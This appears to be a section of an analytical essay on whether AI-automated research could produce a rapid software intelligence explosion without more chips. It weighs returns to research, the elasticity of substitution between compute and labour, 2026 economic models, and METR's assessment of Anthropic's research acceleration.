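The objection has most force against the hardware growth in the update's central scenario. In the two years around full automation, hardware efficiency rises by about 4 orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by 6 or 7. A 10,000-fold hardware improvement in two years is very hard to believe, given how long chips take to make and install. Without it, the scenario would still include a huge improvement in software, though probably less than 6 or 7 orders of magnitude, because in the model better hardware also speeds up software research.

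Other critics expect full automation to come later. Kannegieter, who presented a review of the report to Davidson, gives five independent arguments for extending its median timelines. Later automation doesn't necessarily mean a slower takeoff. In Davidson's model, if the effective compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because weaker AI starts helping with research sooner. Davidson's own strongest case for a slow takeoff is closer to the chip objection. It includes the difficulty of expanding fabs, the years new researchers need before they become useful, and the possibility that software progress depends on better hardware.

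Newer models don't necessarily treat construction delays more carefully. GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, implies that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI itself calls dubious. Epoch AI expects smaller economic effects than GATE predicts, partly because the model does "not very explicitly" represent delays such as the years needed to build a data center or a fab.

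## Whether AI can keep improving without many more chips

Software would have to improve about tenfold a year to complete Davidson's takeoff in three years on a fixed stock of chips. That is roughly twice as many doublings a year as in the recent past. AI that does research could plausibly double the pace for a while. Sustaining that pace is harder, because the easy ideas run out and because labs test ideas by running experiments on chips. If research needs ever more experiments, chip fabrication will again limit progress, because labs will need more chips to run them.

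### The condition for acceleration

If a lab has automated its software research and gets no new chips, making its AI twice as efficient lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it has. But it has also used up some of its best ideas, so the next doubling takes more work. Davidson treats whether progress speeds up as an empirical question about the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above one and slows down if it is below one.

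Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just over six months. At 3.6, ten doublings take two and a half months. At 0.4, the third doubling takes eight months and the fourth almost two years.

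The software loop is the fastest, but Davidson and colleagues give it about even odds of accelerating, lower than their odds for either chip loop.

The 1.2 estimate is for computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates of 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

Estimates of this kind may be too high because labs also gave their researchers many more chips over the same years. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also count chips for experiments and assume that research input tripled each year. With that figure in place of staff growth, Tadepalli's estimate would fall to 0.84.

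Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If their chip stock stopped growing, labs might soon run out of improvements that work at the scale their chips allow. But labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs, and with a fixed stock they would look for different ones.

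The estimates may be too low because they mostly measure reductions in the computation needed to get the same result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls such models something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. One estimate that also includes later stages of training is that software progress is tenfold a year. If research input tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1.

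A takeoff can be fast without accelerating, because automation might speed up research a great deal before diminishing returns set in. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be dramatic, but it isn't obviously enough to take AI far beyond human ability.

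### How research compute could bring the bottleneck back

Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r),

where Y is research effort, K is research compute, L is cognitive labour (human and AI) and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily labour can replace compute. At a high elasticity, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing.

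If a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, then Y = 1. If K stays fixed at 1 and r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows, and Y can never exceed 0.5^(1/r). This ceiling is 2 when the elasticity is 0.5 (r = −1) and 16 when it is 0.8 (r = −0.25). If the elasticity is one or more, Y has no ceiling.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
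|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Even if research effort can rise to 16 times its present level, software progress slows once effort stops rising, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose that software has been improving threefold a year with a return of 1.2, so research input has been growing 2.5-fold a year. AI then raises research effort to 16 times its present level overnight, and a fixed supply of chips keeps it there. The first tenfold gain in software takes about five months, the second almost three years, and the third more than eighteen years.

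If research compute instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have since 2024, the ceiling rises with it and the same thousandfold gain takes 3.3 years. At 3.3-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as an estimate of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, it takes 2.8 years. So an objector who accepts an elasticity of 0.8 can't rely only on the claim that chip production won't surge, because growth at today's pace might be enough if AI labour became abundant quickly. At an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.5-fold growth, the thousandfold gain would take 5.5 years, compared with 6.3 without any AI researchers, and the objection would hold comfortably.

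The ceiling also depends on a, which here is compute's initial share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If research spending as a whole splits the same way, a is about two thirds, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.8 falls from 16 to 5.

### Why AI research may differ from a factory

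Epoch AI, which put forward this version of the objection, cited an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. In a reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that this elasticity would cap software progress at about six times its current pace, and that economists' estimates in general imply caps between 2 and 100 times that pace.

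He considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Low caps would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could speed up software progress only a few times over, even though they could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and optimise every layer of the code.

Factory data are also a poor guide to the question. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. And they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best.

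Davidson's most important reply is that K wouldn't stay fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. The objector can answer that the useful experiments are nearly as large as the largest training runs, which grow as everything else improves. But over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments near that size fell. Davidson argues that software progress would have slowed if those experiments were a bottleneck. This is good evidence that labs can learn from experiments far smaller than frontier training runs. It is weaker evidence that software could keep improving on a fixed supply of chips, because labs were adding staff and total research compute throughout the decade.

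Davidson concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would limit progress only after a few orders of magnitude of improvement. He estimates a 10–40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of progress in under a year without more hardware. His calculations use a = 0.5, which gives a cap of 32 when r = −0.2. Setting a to two thirds lowers that cap to about 8, which is below the level he calls implausible.

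### What the labs' own spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate the elasticity using data from AI labs. They collected wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If compute per employee rises by a larger proportion than wages rise relative to chip prices, the elasticity is above one.

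With raw research compute as the input, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead use the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute, the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

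Both answers come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a larger share of their budgets on it, which suggests that it can substitute for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still shifted their budgets towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use more researchers instead.

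Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Once they control for training compute, prices can explain only differences in headcount, so the estimate near zero contains almost no information about experiments. They acknowledge that the assumed ratio could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The error would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

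The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also fragile. The estimated elasticity of substitution falls to 1.49, with a large margin of error, in data from 2020 onwards. It is 0.89 when chip prices are calculated differently, which is just low enough to imply a ceiling on the pace of progress again, though that ceiling would be several hundred times the current pace if a = 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful than their data. They show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below one, a software explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly one, fixed chips put no ceiling on research effort, but doubling labour raises it by only 41% when compute has half the weight. A software explosion then requires the return to research to exceed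 two instead of one.

### What the 2026 models add

Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which the simpler models combine. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already handles, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle at all. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows progress. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to both efficiency and capability must therefore exceed one.

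He estimates capability from the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. After removing the part of that growth due to increasing compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency return is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed one in 49% of his simulations.

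Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers as "compute", so a shortage of chips for experiments would presumably lower the 49% figure. In practice, AI researchers and experiments have to share the same stock of chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

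Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that, with no growth in compute or human labour, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Even if the full speed-up were real and came from those 16 points, it would be only 9% per point.

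The 15% threshold assumes that software improves threefold a year. At tenfold, the highest estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it with a gain per point of 9%. But engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true speed-up was twofold, the gain per point was about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

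They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than gains from human labour did. This supports the view that extra AI labour soon runs out of easy improvements, though the result comes from a single run on a narrow task.

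Ord warns against relying too heavily on any of these estimates. A return above one today is some evidence for an explosion, but the return can change later, and when it is close to one, noisy data can't show whether it is above or below. His minimum cycle time is less of an obstacle for software than for fabs. If training a new model takes three months, each cycle has to improve software only 1.8-fold to reach a tenfold improvement in a year.

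### Anthropic's acceleration

The most direct evidence on AI-driven research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one on the main benchmark measure (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

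A three-year takeoff with a fixed stock of chips requires roughly a doubling of the pace. But Anthropic's stock wasn't fixed, and its spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This favours the software side, because if training compute kept growing at its old rate, software's contribution must have more than doubled for the total to double.

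Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that accounting for those extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles.

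Even if METR's 80% is right, it doesn't show how much AI would have achieved without new chips. A twofold speed-up is also too small to estimate the elasticity from. Ten times the labour on fixed compute gives a speed-up of 1.8 to 4.3 across all the elasticities in the table above, and the speed-ups differ widely only when labour has grown a thousandfold.

An experiment inside a lab could provide more evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human staff. A lab could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would cost even less.
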